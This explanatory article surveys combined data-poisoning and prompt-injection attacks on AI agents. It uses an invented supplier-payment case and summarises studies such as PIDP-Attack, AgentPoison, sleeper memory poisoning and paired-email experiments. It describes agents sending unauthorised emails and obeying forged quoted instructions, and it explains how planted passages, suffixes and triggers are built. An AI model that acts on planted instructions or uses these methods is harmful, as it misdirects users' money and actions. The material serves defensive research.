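# Combined data poisoning and prompt injection attacks on AI agents, and the limits of an agent's own suspicion

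## How false data and planted instructions reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model that reads information, calls software tools and works through several steps on a user's behalf. Companies use agents to sort email, search the web, write code and handle routine office tasks such as paying bills. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, so an outsider can plant instructions in the text, which security researchers call prompt injection, or corrupt the information the agent relies on, which they call data poisoning. A combined attack uses poisoned data and planted instructions together.

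Risk lists usually treat prompt injection and data poisoning separately, although an attacker can combine them. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, published a new list for language-model applications. It ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although few recorded incidents trace back to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Data and model poisoning has its own entry further down, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. OWASP's list for agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises, similarly separates hijacking an agent's goal from poisoning its memory.

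### The agent's working loop

Take an invented case. A furniture company runs an agent in its accounts department, and a clerk types a request to pay this month's invoice from a supplier, Halden Timber. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break an agent's work into six steps, and the payment fits them closely:

1. The agent receives its prompts: standing orders from the developer (the system prompt) and the clerk's request.
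2. It may search a document store, here the company's supplier records, for Halden's bank details.
3. It may reason in writing about what to do next.
4. It produces a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. An early call might open the invoice in the mailbox.
5. Ordinary software executes the call.
6. The result comes back as more text, and the agent returns to step 2 with that text added to what it already has.

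After a few rounds the agent calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number.

A conventional program receives commands and data through separate channels, but an agent keeps the clerk's request, the supplier record, the invoice and any saved notes in a single text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how the system joins its sources into one sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model processes. The same layers of the network handle all of these tokens, regardless of how much each source deserves trust.

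In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. For example, someone who cannot move a company's money could write an invoice that gets its accounts agent to do so.

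Developers use role tags to label each part of the model's input as the system's, the user's, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. They intend the model to use tool output as information and never obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied models' internal activity to find out why prompt injection works. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Passages of the model's reasoning registered as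 reasoning at 85% under the correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% with user tags around the entire conversation, so the style of the text affected the probe's reading more than the tags did.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so this confusion can't be measured directly in closed commercial models, but an attack the group built on the same idea worked on several of them.

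### Where an attacker can put instructions and false facts

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it does what the attacker wants. It is direct when the attacker writes in the channel meant for the user, and indirect when the instructions are in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or an invoice. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that third parties carry out indirect attacks, which often harm the user.

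Data poisoning corrupts the data an agent depends on, which can be its training set, document store or memory. Developers scrape training data from many sources, and NIST describes one way to poison it. Publishers of large datasets distribute lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change their content. Poisoned examples can leave a backdoor in the model, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

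False data in a document store can reach a model without a training run. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever scores stored passages by how similar their meaning is to the query and gives the closest few to the model. An attacker has to add a passage that contains the false claim and scores well for the likely query. Agents that search the web are, in effect, using a store that strangers can edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents kept returning to the same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. In their simulation, which did not change the live web, adding as few as 13 words to one search result could put an entity of the attacker's choosing into an agent's reports.

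An agent's memory consists of notes that it saves in one session and retrieves in later ones, so a false note can outlast the document it came from.

The term "data poisoning" is used in different ways. NIST discusses it as an attack on training data and lists a poisoned knowledge base among indirect prompt injections. A wider sense, which includes false data an agent reads while working, suits agents better because a false bank record does damage without containing an instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. In what they call attribution confusion, the agent mistakes text in its data for a command from its user. In judgment manipulation, the agent makes no such mistake, but the data it has to read to make a decision distorts that decision.

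They also propose a test for sound judgment. Write J(q, d) for the agent's decision on a request q, given data d. The decision should stay the same,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

for any inserted text δ that does not change the correct answer. An agent that meets this condition would ignore self-praise in a scientific paper it was reviewing. A false account number in a supplier record is a harder case. It bears directly on the answer, so the condition does not obviously cover it, and an agent could satisfy the condition perfectly and still pay the wrong account.

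### One payment under attack

Suppose first that Halden's attacker uses only false data. He plants a forged letter in the supplier records, saying that Halden has changed banks and giving the attacker's account as the new one. The agent searches for Halden's details, finds the letter and pays the attacker. The letter doesn't address the agent or ask for anything odd, so a human clerk could fall for it too, and a filter that looks for commands would not catch it.

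An attacker who plants only an instruction leaves the company's records unaltered. For example, the attacker sends an invoice containing an instruction, perhaps in a colour that no human reader would notice, to send the money to a different account. The account number in the company's records then contradicts the one in the invoice, so an agent that compares them has a reason to stop.

A combined attack removes the contradiction. The invoice contains a routine instruction to use the latest payment notice on file, and a forged notice on file supplies the account. The instruction leads the agent to a notice that an ordinary search might have ranked too low to return, and the agent then finds support there for an instruction that would otherwise have none.

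*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines data poisoning and prompt injection against systems that search for passages to answer questions. The attacker appends an instruction to the user's query, along with a question of the attacker's own. The search then tends to retrieve poisoned passages that open with the same question, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. But the attacker does need a compromised plug-in or relay between the user and the system, which is more access than the sender of an invoice has.

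Poisoned training data can also make a model more likely to obey an instruction planted later. Suppose the furniture company trains its agent further on old correspondence, and the attacker has added examples that teach it to obey instructions accompanied by a certain phrase. Months later, an invoice arrives containing that phrase and an instruction, and the agent complies where a model without the poisoned training might have ignored the instruction. NIST notes that researchers have found backdoors in pre-trained models that persist through both further training by downstream users and additional safety training.

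In another combination, the planted instruction makes the agent store the false data itself. In January the agent summarises a brochure, and a line in the brochure gets it to save a note that Halden has changed banks. In March the clerk asks the agent to make the payment. The agent no longer has the brochure in front of it, but it retrieves the note as part of its own records and uses the account given there. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call this sleeper memory poisoning in *Hidden in Memory*. Their attacker has no direct access to the memory store and takes no part in the later session.

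### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. An attempt can fail because the agent never saw the poison, or because it saw the poison and did not act on it, and these failures have little in common. Zhang and colleagues separate them. Let E be the event that the altered text reaches the agent and M the event that the agent's report mentions the attacker's product. No report in their experiments mentioned the product without exposure, so

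Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E].

If the forged letter turns up in 60% of searches for Halden's details, and the agent pays the forged account in half of those cases, the attacker gets the money in 30% of runs. A memory attack has an extra stage, because the agent must write the false note, retrieve it later and then use it. Pulipaka and colleagues count the attack as a success only if all three happen. If the agent writes the note in 90% of attempts, retrieves it in 70% of those cases and uses it in 60% of the cases where it is retrieved, the attack succeeds about 38% of the time.

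An attack's success rate can depend mainly on whether the agent ever reaches the planted text, and a low rate for that reason is very little evidence about the agent's judgment. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios and found that, over the first three positions, each turn of delay before the planted text appeared cut the odds of success about threefold. The paper attributes this to task length, because the later the text was placed, the more scenarios the agent finished before reaching it.

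For some attacks, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the agent framework OpenClaw, loaded the false content into the agent's files beforehand and measured only what followed. This is a sensible way to isolate the later stage, but anyone who reads the result as an end-to-end rate will overestimate the danger. Such conditions are easy to miss. In the abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper, 38–51% looks like a share of all reports, but the introduction makes clear that it is a share of the runs in which the search engine returned the altered text.

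Studies also differ in what they count as reaching the goal. *AttackEval* (2026) scores a prompt as successful if it gets past a filter, before any model has acted on it. *PIDP-Attack* looks for an exact string in the answer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) requires the agent to carry out the attacker's chosen action, which a program verifies. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) is stricter still in one of its tasks, where the agent must open a connection for the attacker and someone must read the secrets. A single run of the Halden attack could pass a filter, produce a summary naming the forged account and end without a payment. It would succeed by the first two standards and fail by the others.

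An attack's success rate can vary widely with its goal, even against the same model. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), attacks with a fixed goal succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% of the time on AgentDojo, a common test environment for agents. Attacks aimed at an incorrect result close to the user's own task succeeded 13.7% of the time, and 32.4% when the attacker had three tries. Paying the right supplier at the wrong account would be an example of such a result.

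Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) let an attacker revise the text over up to 64 attempts per task, and the attack success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks reached 40.57% when the goal was to make the agent give a false answer, but only 7.90% when the goal was to make it change something in an application.

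The closest published match to the supplier case is probably the procurement task in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), where injected documents succeeded in 62.8% of trials. The study scored what models wrote, so this figure doesn't measure how often payments would be stolen.

### What it means for an agent to be wary

An attack can fail because the agent never saw the planted material, so failure does not prove that the agent distrusted anything. Wariness, an agent's own distrust of a source, must be measured separately, and people use the word for three different observations. The agent can give the forged letter a 3 out of 10 when an experimenter asks for a rating. It can add a caveat to its final answer, telling the clerk that the bank details changed recently and should be checked. Or it can act differently, by holding the payment until the clerk confirms the account.

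An agent's suspicion prevents the loss only if the agent withholds the payment. The agent can give the letter a low rating and still pay, or pay first and warn afterwards, which helps only if the bank can recall the transfer. Doubts in the agent's intermediate reasoning are weaker evidence than a caveat in its answer, because a clerk who reads only the final answer never sees them.

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, a reviewer recorded for every run whether the attack succeeded and, separately, whether the agent's final response told the user about the suspicious content. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* makes a related distinction for detectors that read a model's internal activity. Such a detector may detect that an injection is present, or even that the model has recognised it, without showing whether the injection controls the response.

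Measuring a change in action also requires a baseline. If the accounts agent holds every payment above £10,000 for approval, it will hold the forged one too, whether or not it suspects the letter.

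## What theory says about judging a source by reading it

An agent can tell a forged letter from a genuine one only if it can see some difference between them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider the case where it can't. In the first version, from May 2026, they argued informally that such an agent must make one kind of mistake or another. They added a short proof in a November revision.

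### Two situations that look the same

In one state of the world, w⁺, Halden Timber has changed banks, so paying the new account is right. In another, w⁻, an attacker forged the letter, so paying is wrong. Suppose the accounts agent has the same information in both states, including the clerk's request, its saved notes and the results of any checks it has run.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian divide what the agent observes into evidence it has verified, z, and information it has not, u. In state w the agent observes

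O(w) = (z(w), u(w)).

The attacker in w⁻ must be able to produce u by changing only the inputs he controls, and the verified evidence must not rule this out. The two states are indistinguishable if O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

A policy is any rule that turns an observation into a probability p of acting. It can involve long reasoning or a coin toss, but it has the same observation to work from in both states, so p is the same in both. In w⁻ the agent therefore pays the attacker with probability p, and in w⁺ it refuses a legitimate payment with probability 1 − p. The two error rates satisfy

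p + (1 − p) = 1,

so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way will be wrong every time in one of the two states. A more capable model can't escape this, because the proof assumes nothing about how the policy arrives at p.

The theorem leaves open which error is worse. Let q be the share of such cases that are attacks, L the loss from paying an attacker and C the cost of refusing a genuine supplier. The expected cost per case is

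p·q·L + (1 − p)(1 − q)·C.

The agent minimizes this by always paying when qL is smaller than (1 − q)C and always refusing when qL is larger. An agent that always pays could therefore be making the best available choice even though it loses money to every forger.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, prove that a model can't determine a text's origin from signs in the text that an attacker could also write. If the same text could have come from either of two origins, a model that reads only the text can't tell which one produced it, so anyone able to write that text gains whatever extra trust the model gives to the more reliable origin. A cryptographic tag avoids the problem if software checks it outside the text, using a key the attacker doesn't have.

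*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses the same two-world construction to study honesty. A question has an answer in one world but not in the other, and the paper proves that a policy conditioning only on the question can't be honest in both.

### An experiment with paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how well models use the information they do have. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails for an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, for instance under a company policy. The other had a neutral clause, such as one saying that an automated reply would be fine.

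Only the user's prompt could give real authorisation. One prompt asked the assistant just to read and summarise, while the other authorised it to reply. The experiment measured how often the assistant sent an email, which it should never have done under the first prompt and nearly always under the second. The attack used a false claim in a single email and did not poison a document store or memory.

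| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false authority | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Without the false claim of authority, LLaMA overstepped the summary-only request about half the time, and adding the claim raised that rate by only roughly four percentage points. SecAlign, a version of LLaMA trained to resist prompt injection, overstepped far more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have targeted recognisable injection patterns or conflicted with a system prompt that allowed some actions and not others. That system prompt also told the assistant to send emails directly without asking the user first, which removed the easiest way of checking.

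These mistakes are not examples of the theorem, because the assistant could see the user's prompt, which was enough to determine whether to send. A better model could therefore have got every case right.

Two commercial-style filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, were tested on picking out the emails that claimed authority, given only the emails themselves. Their AUROC scores, which measure the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless email, were 0.43 and 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

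A second experiment came closer to the situation in the theorem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked an assistant running on the same model, revising its emails over up to 15 rounds in each of three runs per scenario. The attacker got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. In one example, the assistant had flagged the original email as a prompt injection but treated the forged quotation as the user's own instruction.

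The best of these emails also worked on other models without further revision, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. An assistant that can't see the user's sent mail may have no way to tell a forged quotation from a real one. An assistant with access to the sent folder can tell the difference, but only by searching it.

### How many suspicious sources are really poisoned

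Most real sources are not perfect forgeries, and an agent's suspicion can carry some information about them. How much information it carries depends on how common poisoned sources are.

As an illustration, take 10,000 sources of which 1% are poisoned. Suppose that the agent becomes suspicious of 90% of the poisoned ones and, by mistake, of 5% of the clean ones. It flags 90 of the 100 poisoned sources and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of flagged sources that are poisoned is

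90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

So about 85% of the agent's suspicions are false alarms, even though it catches 90% of poisoned sources. Catching all 100 poisoned sources would raise the share of correct suspicions only from about 15% to about 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to about 65%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system.

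Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, used the error rates of a real prompt-injection detector to calculate how often its alarms would be correct at different rates of attack. Such detectors are separate classifiers that screen text before a model reads it. If one input in ten were an attack, 89.3% of the alarms would be correct. That falls to 43.1% at one in a hundred and 7.0% at one in a thousand. This drop would be hard to predict from the detector's score on F1, the usual combined measure of accuracy, which was above 0.98 out of 1. The calculation holds the error rates fixed, so it overstates the detector's performance if attackers adapt.

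A 15% warning is still useful. If the accounts agent is about to pay a £20,000 invoice and there is a 15% chance that the bank details are forged, the expected loss is about £3,000, far more than the cost of a phone call to check them. Refusing the payment is harder to justify, because the agent would turn away more than five genuine suppliers for every forger (later sections cover measured trade-offs between harm and refusal). The 1% figure is also less relevant to a payment that an attacker has reason to target.

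### When a second source adds evidence

An agent that doubts one record can look for another that agrees with it. Whether this helps depends on why the two records agree, and a likelihood ratio measures how much it helps. This ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

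As a second illustration, suppose that before the agent looks at any record, there is a 1% chance that Halden has moved to a particular new account, which is odds of 1 to 99. A record would show the move 80% of the time if it had happened and 2% of the time if it hadn't, so a record that shows it has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. One such record raises the odds to 40 to 99, a probability of about 29%.

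If a second record is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by another 40, to 1,600 to 99, or a probability of about 94%. A false report in one record doesn't make a false report in the other more likely, so both would name the same wrong account only by an unlikely coincidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, makes the same point about two witnesses who tell the same unusual story. The assumption of independence is old, and Cournot states it explicitly in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation, 2019), where he requires that the causes of one witness's errors have no connection with those of the other.

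Now suppose one attacker wrote both records, and the second appears whenever the first does. Once the agent has read the first, it would see the second with probability 1 whether or not Halden had moved. The second record's likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 1 = 1, and the probability stays at 29%.

In practice the agent won't know which case it is in. Let c be the chance that whoever supplied the first record also controls the second and makes it repeat the first. The second record's likelihood ratio is then

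[c + 0.80(1 − c)] / [c + 0.02(1 − c)].

Even a modest suspicion of common authorship makes the agreement much weaker evidence. With c at 10%, the ratio falls from 40 to about 7 and the final probability from 94% to 74%. With c at 50%, the final probability is 42%.

Kawada and Kellis found that the models they tested largely discounted an exact repeat of a message but took account of a second message that differed from the first, which gives an attacker a reason to reword the second record. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested a check for rewording based on whether a report adds new names and quotations. The check cut the share of reworded false stories that a model judge accepted from 67% to 41% in the least favourable condition, and to 14% on real articles. However, it recognised only 17% of ordinary articles derived from a shared source, and an attacker could weaken it by inventing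 fresh details. The signals of dependence that the study tested did not detect sources that coordinate without copying each other.

Adding more agents doesn't help much if they all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) gave several agents a shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) observed that telling a model to discount repetition can also make it give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy.

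### When the agent can escape the dilemma

The theorem applies only to states that the agent cannot tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that every deployment contains such a pair, and they note that a trusted verifier can remove the ambiguity. If the clerk phones Halden on a number that the company held before the letter arrived, the answer will differ between the real move and the forgery. The agent's observations then differ too, so the theorem no longer applies to those two states. A number printed in the letter would not work, because the attacker could have supplied that too.

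They do expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because an attacker can keep inventing new circumstances, while each verification method covers only some of them. This prediction is plausible, but the proof does not establish it.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI security agents on poisoned reference material and gives some evidence about which cases are difficult. The agents reliably rejected false claims once they examined local evidence that refuted them. They were inconsistent when rejecting a claim depended on what the model already knew, and they consistently adopted claims when the refuting evidence lay outside what they could see. But none of the agents tried the extra steps that could have exposed those claims, such as checking the exact software version or probing the running program. Some false claims may have seemed indistinguishable from true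 ones only because the agents did not investigate further.

*ContextLure* (2026), which studies attacks that exploit an agent's earlier conversations, separates provenance from permission. A verified signature could show that a letter came from Halden without showing that the agent is allowed to pay £20,000 because of it.

Another option is to restrict what the agent can do after it reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that injections are harmless if, from the first untrusted read onwards, a monitor blocks every tool call they could make. The basic theorem covers an injection that makes one call, and defending against an injected program also requires a sandbox. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the monitor prevents harmful calls by blocking legitimate ones as well. The accounts agent has to read Halden's invoice before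 paying it, so a monitor that blocked the payment tool after that read would also stop genuine payments.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument seems to have no scholarly rebuttal so far. The most direct published reply is a practitioner's blog post from June 2026, *The Prompt Injection Impossibility*, which accepts their conclusion and argues for several layers of defence. It recommends hard limits, such as file permissions and firewall rules, over instructions that planted text might override. It also describes their May argument as a formal proof, although the argument had not yet been formally proved.

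The post pairs that argument with *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), a separate result about software that rewrites prompts before a model reads them. If similar prompts always get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass through unchanged, the software can't make every output safe. Safe prompts run up to the boundary with unsafe ones, so software that meets both conditions must also leave some prompt on the boundary unchanged. The result doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt, so this limit doesn't apply to an agent that can decline to pay.

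## Experiments that pair a poisoned document store with an injected instruction

An agent can catch some forgeries by comparing its sources, which gives an attacker a reason to corrupt more than one source. PIDP-Attack, which Wang, Liu and colleagues published in March 2026, corrupts both the user's question and the document store.

### How PIDP-Attack works

The attacker can add a short suffix to every question through the compromised plug-in or relay. He also needs a way to add a handful of passages to the store, which he might have if the company loads new documents automatically. He can't see inside the retriever or the language model, or change the system prompt.

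He starts by choosing a target question, S. The attack then runs as follows:

1. A small language model writes a false answer to S, called a⁻, and five passages of about 100 words each that support it.
2. The attacker puts S at the start of each passage and adds the passages to the store.
3. A user asks some other question, q. The suffix adds S to it, with an instruction to answer S.
4. The planted passages contain S too, so they score well against this longer question and usually take most or all of the five places available.
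5. The language model reads an instruction to answer S and several passages that agree on the false answer, and it gives that answer.

In the paper's own example, a user asks about laws passed in 2010 and receives the name of a film director.

The attacker's aim can be written as a formula. Let D be the store, P the planted passages, R the retriever, k the number of passages it returns, G the language model and δ(S) the suffix. The attacker chooses the suffix and at most n passages to maximise

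E_q[ 1( a⁻ ∈ G(q ⊕ δ(S), R(q ⊕ δ(S), D ∪ P, k)) ) ].

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the response contains the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the success rate across users' questions. The suffix appears twice because it affects both the search and the response. The experiments used a suffix from a fixed template without optimizing it, so an attacker who optimized it might succeed more often.

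Wang and colleagues used three public collections of questions, each with its own store of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Natural Questions contains questions about single facts, HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one document, and MS MARCO resembles web search. The eight models were Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Granite 3.3 8B. All have open weights, and none was among the strongest models of early 2026. Each model answered 100 questions from each collection.

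The system had no added defences, and its prompt told the model to answer only from the retrieved passages. This setup favours an attacker who controls those passages.

### What the instruction and the passages each contribute

Averaged across the three collections, the suffix alone succeeded 45.8% of the time, poisoning alone 92%, and the two together 98.1%. The poisoning figure comes from PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that plants passages written for one specific question. The 92% is close to the 90% success rate with five malicious documents that *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, cites from earlier work.

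On Natural Questions, the combined attack beat PoisonedRAG by 4 to 16 percentage points on seven of the eight models. The eighth, Granite, gave the false answer every time under both attacks. The gains were 5 to 12 points on MS MARCO and 0 to 7 on HotpotQA, where PoisonedRAG's success rate was already high.

If the two single attacks were independent routes to the same goal, an attacker who used both would succeed with probability

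1 − (1 − 0.458)(1 − 0.92) ≈ 95.7%.

The measured rate is 2.4 points higher, but this may not mean that the parts reinforce each other slightly, because the inputs to this calculation aren't comparable. The 45.8% comes from only three models and counts a response as a success if it contains any significant word from the attacker's question. The other two figures come from all eight models and require the exact false answer. Wang and colleagues say the suffix alone often scores close to zero by that stricter standard.

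The two attackers also have different goals. PoisonedRAG's attacker knows what the user will ask and wants a wrong answer to it, while PIDP's attacker doesn't know the question and wants the system to answer a different one. No single outcome counts as success for both, so 95.7% is only a rough benchmark.

A more useful comparison accounts for what each attacker must know. The rates below count only responses that give the exact false answer, and each is an average over the same eight models.

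| Attack | Must know the user's question | Alters the question | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-optimised suffix (GCG), no planted passages | No | Yes | 3.1% |
| Generic planted passages, no suffix | No | No | 1.9% |
| PoisonedRAG | Yes | No | 92.0% |
| PIDP-Attack | No | Yes | 98.1% |

An attacker who can't predict the user's question rarely succeeds with either attack alone, and using both independently would succeed about 5% of the time. The combined attack succeeds 98.1% of the time. Its success rate is six percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's, but its main advantage is that one set of planted passages works whatever the user asks.

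The first two rows use a different suffix and different passages from PIDP-Attack, so neither is exactly that attack with one half removed. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), which examines what success rates measure once a system has defences, uses more careful controls. It checks whether a false answer depends on the planted passages, whether one passage would have been enough, and whether an attack that seems to need both poisoned and legitimate evidence actually needs both.

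Wang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to better retrieval, since the suffix makes the planted passages more likely to reach the model. That fits the results on Natural Questions, where planted passages made up 99% of retrieved passages under PIDP-Attack and 96% under PoisonedRAG. But on MS MARCO, PIDP-Attack had a higher average success rate than PoisonedRAG (95.5% against 87.3%) even though its share of planted passages was lower (84% against 88%).

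The difference on MS MARCO must have another cause, possibly the injected instruction or an easier target. The combined attack's results come from only three target questions, one per collection, whereas PoisonedRAG had a separate false answer for every question.

Another problem with the HotpotQA target is that its false answer is "yes", which a model could easily produce while correctly answering a yes-or-no question. This may be why the suffix-only and passage-only attacks in the table averaged 9.4% and 5.6% on HotpotQA but scored zero on the other two collections.

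The choice of models probably also makes the attack look more effective than it is. In the full evaluation, PIDP-Attack did worse than PoisonedRAG on some models left out of the main comparison. Some safety-focused models refused under every attack, with success rates near zero.

The earlier PR-Attack also coordinates a prompt with planted documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes the attacker placing a trigger in the prompt and optimising it together with the documents. Wang and colleagues list PR-Attack's average success at 97.2%, less than one percentage point below their own attack. PR-Attack requires the attacker to know the question in advance and have access to the internals of both the retriever and the model, so the two attacks differ much more in what the attacker needs than in how often they succeed.

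### How many planted passages are enough

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the attack in turn for three of the smaller models. Without a document store, the suffix never moved any of the three towards the attacker's topic on Natural Questions or MS MARCO, even by the looser standard. When the system searched a clean store using the altered question, the same suffix scored 90% on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B and 68% with Qwen2 7B, but only 2% with Qwen2.5 7B. The search had retrieved genuine passages about the attacker's topic, and two of the models followed them. The overall figure of 45.8% is an average of results ranging from 0% to 98%.

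They then varied the number of planted passages. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two were enough to make the Llama and Qwen models give the false answer more than 95% of the time. On MS MARCO, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time with one passage, apparently because that passage often failed to reach the model. The success rate passed 90% with five passages.

The attack's success also depends on how many passages the model reads. In the main experiments the attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five, so the model often saw only planted ones. When the retriever returned ten on MS MARCO, the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 97% to 82%. At least half of those ten passages were genuine, so the model had other material to answer from. But returning more passages is not a dependable defence, because it also makes planted ones more likely to be retrieved.

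The attack has practical limits that these rates don't show. A user who asks about office holidays and receives a supplier's account number will probably notice. The danger is greater if another program uses the answer without a person reading it, but the experiments didn't test that. They checked only whether a response contained a particular string, and no model had tools to act on it. An attacker who controls a relay may also be able to rewrite the system's reply directly, which would make poisoning unnecessary.

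### Attacks on agents in 2024

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built AgentPoison, an attack on agents that look up earlier examples in a document store before deciding what to do. The attacker adds a few false examples to the store, each pairing an ordinary request that contains a trigger phrase with a harmful action. When a later request contains the trigger, the agent tends to retrieve these examples and imitate them. The trigger steers the search towards the false examples but doesn't itself instruct the agent to take the harmful action.

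The attacker finds a good trigger by exploiting how the retriever works. A retriever converts each text into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The search for a trigger x minimises

L_uni(x) + λ·L_cpt(x).

The first term is the negative of the average distance from requests containing the trigger to clusters of ordinary requests. The second is the average distance of the triggered requests from their own centre, weighted by λ. When the total is low, triggered requests are close together and far from ordinary ones, so the stored examples nearest to them are the attacker's. Further constraints keep the harmful action likely and the trigger readable. The search uses the retriever's internals, but the resulting triggers also worked on other retrievers.

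Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. They planted 20 poisoned examples in the driving agent's store, 4 in the question-answering agent's and 2 in the health records agent's. The stores held between 700 and 23,000 entries. On average, the agent retrieved only poisoned examples in 81.2% of tests. When that happened, it chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The attacker's intended outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval rate is that high.

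Even 62.6% may be too high. The first two rates multiply to about 48%, so some of the outcomes must have happened another way. One comparison attack on the question-answering agent caused it to retrieve poisoned entries in only 1.2% of tests and never produced the target action afterwards, yet its final outcome rate was 45.1%. That agent answered only about half its questions correctly without any attack, so the outcome measure probably includes ordinary mistakes.

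Without the trigger, the planted examples reduced the agents' accuracy by an average of only 0.74 points, which shows that the poison depends on the trigger. This figure isn't a success rate for poisoning alone, and the experiments didn't test the trigger against a clean store.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported separate and combined attack success rates in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. They tested agents in ten settings, including finance and online retail, using 13 models. The attacker adds a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit and succeeds if the agent uses it. Indirect injections arrive in a tool's output, while memory poisoning plants bad plans among the records of past work that the agent consults. The mixed attack combines these two with direct injection.

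The table's last column shows how often at least one of the three attacks would succeed if they acted independently, calculated from each model's separate success rates. The bottom row averages all 13 models.

| Model | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Poisoned memory | All three | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 62.5% | 10.0% | 89.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8% | 59.7% | 19.8% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
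| Llama 3 70B | 86.2% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 85.5% | 92.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 54.8% | 32.9% |
| Average | 72.7% | 27.6% | 7.9% | 84.3% | 79.4% |

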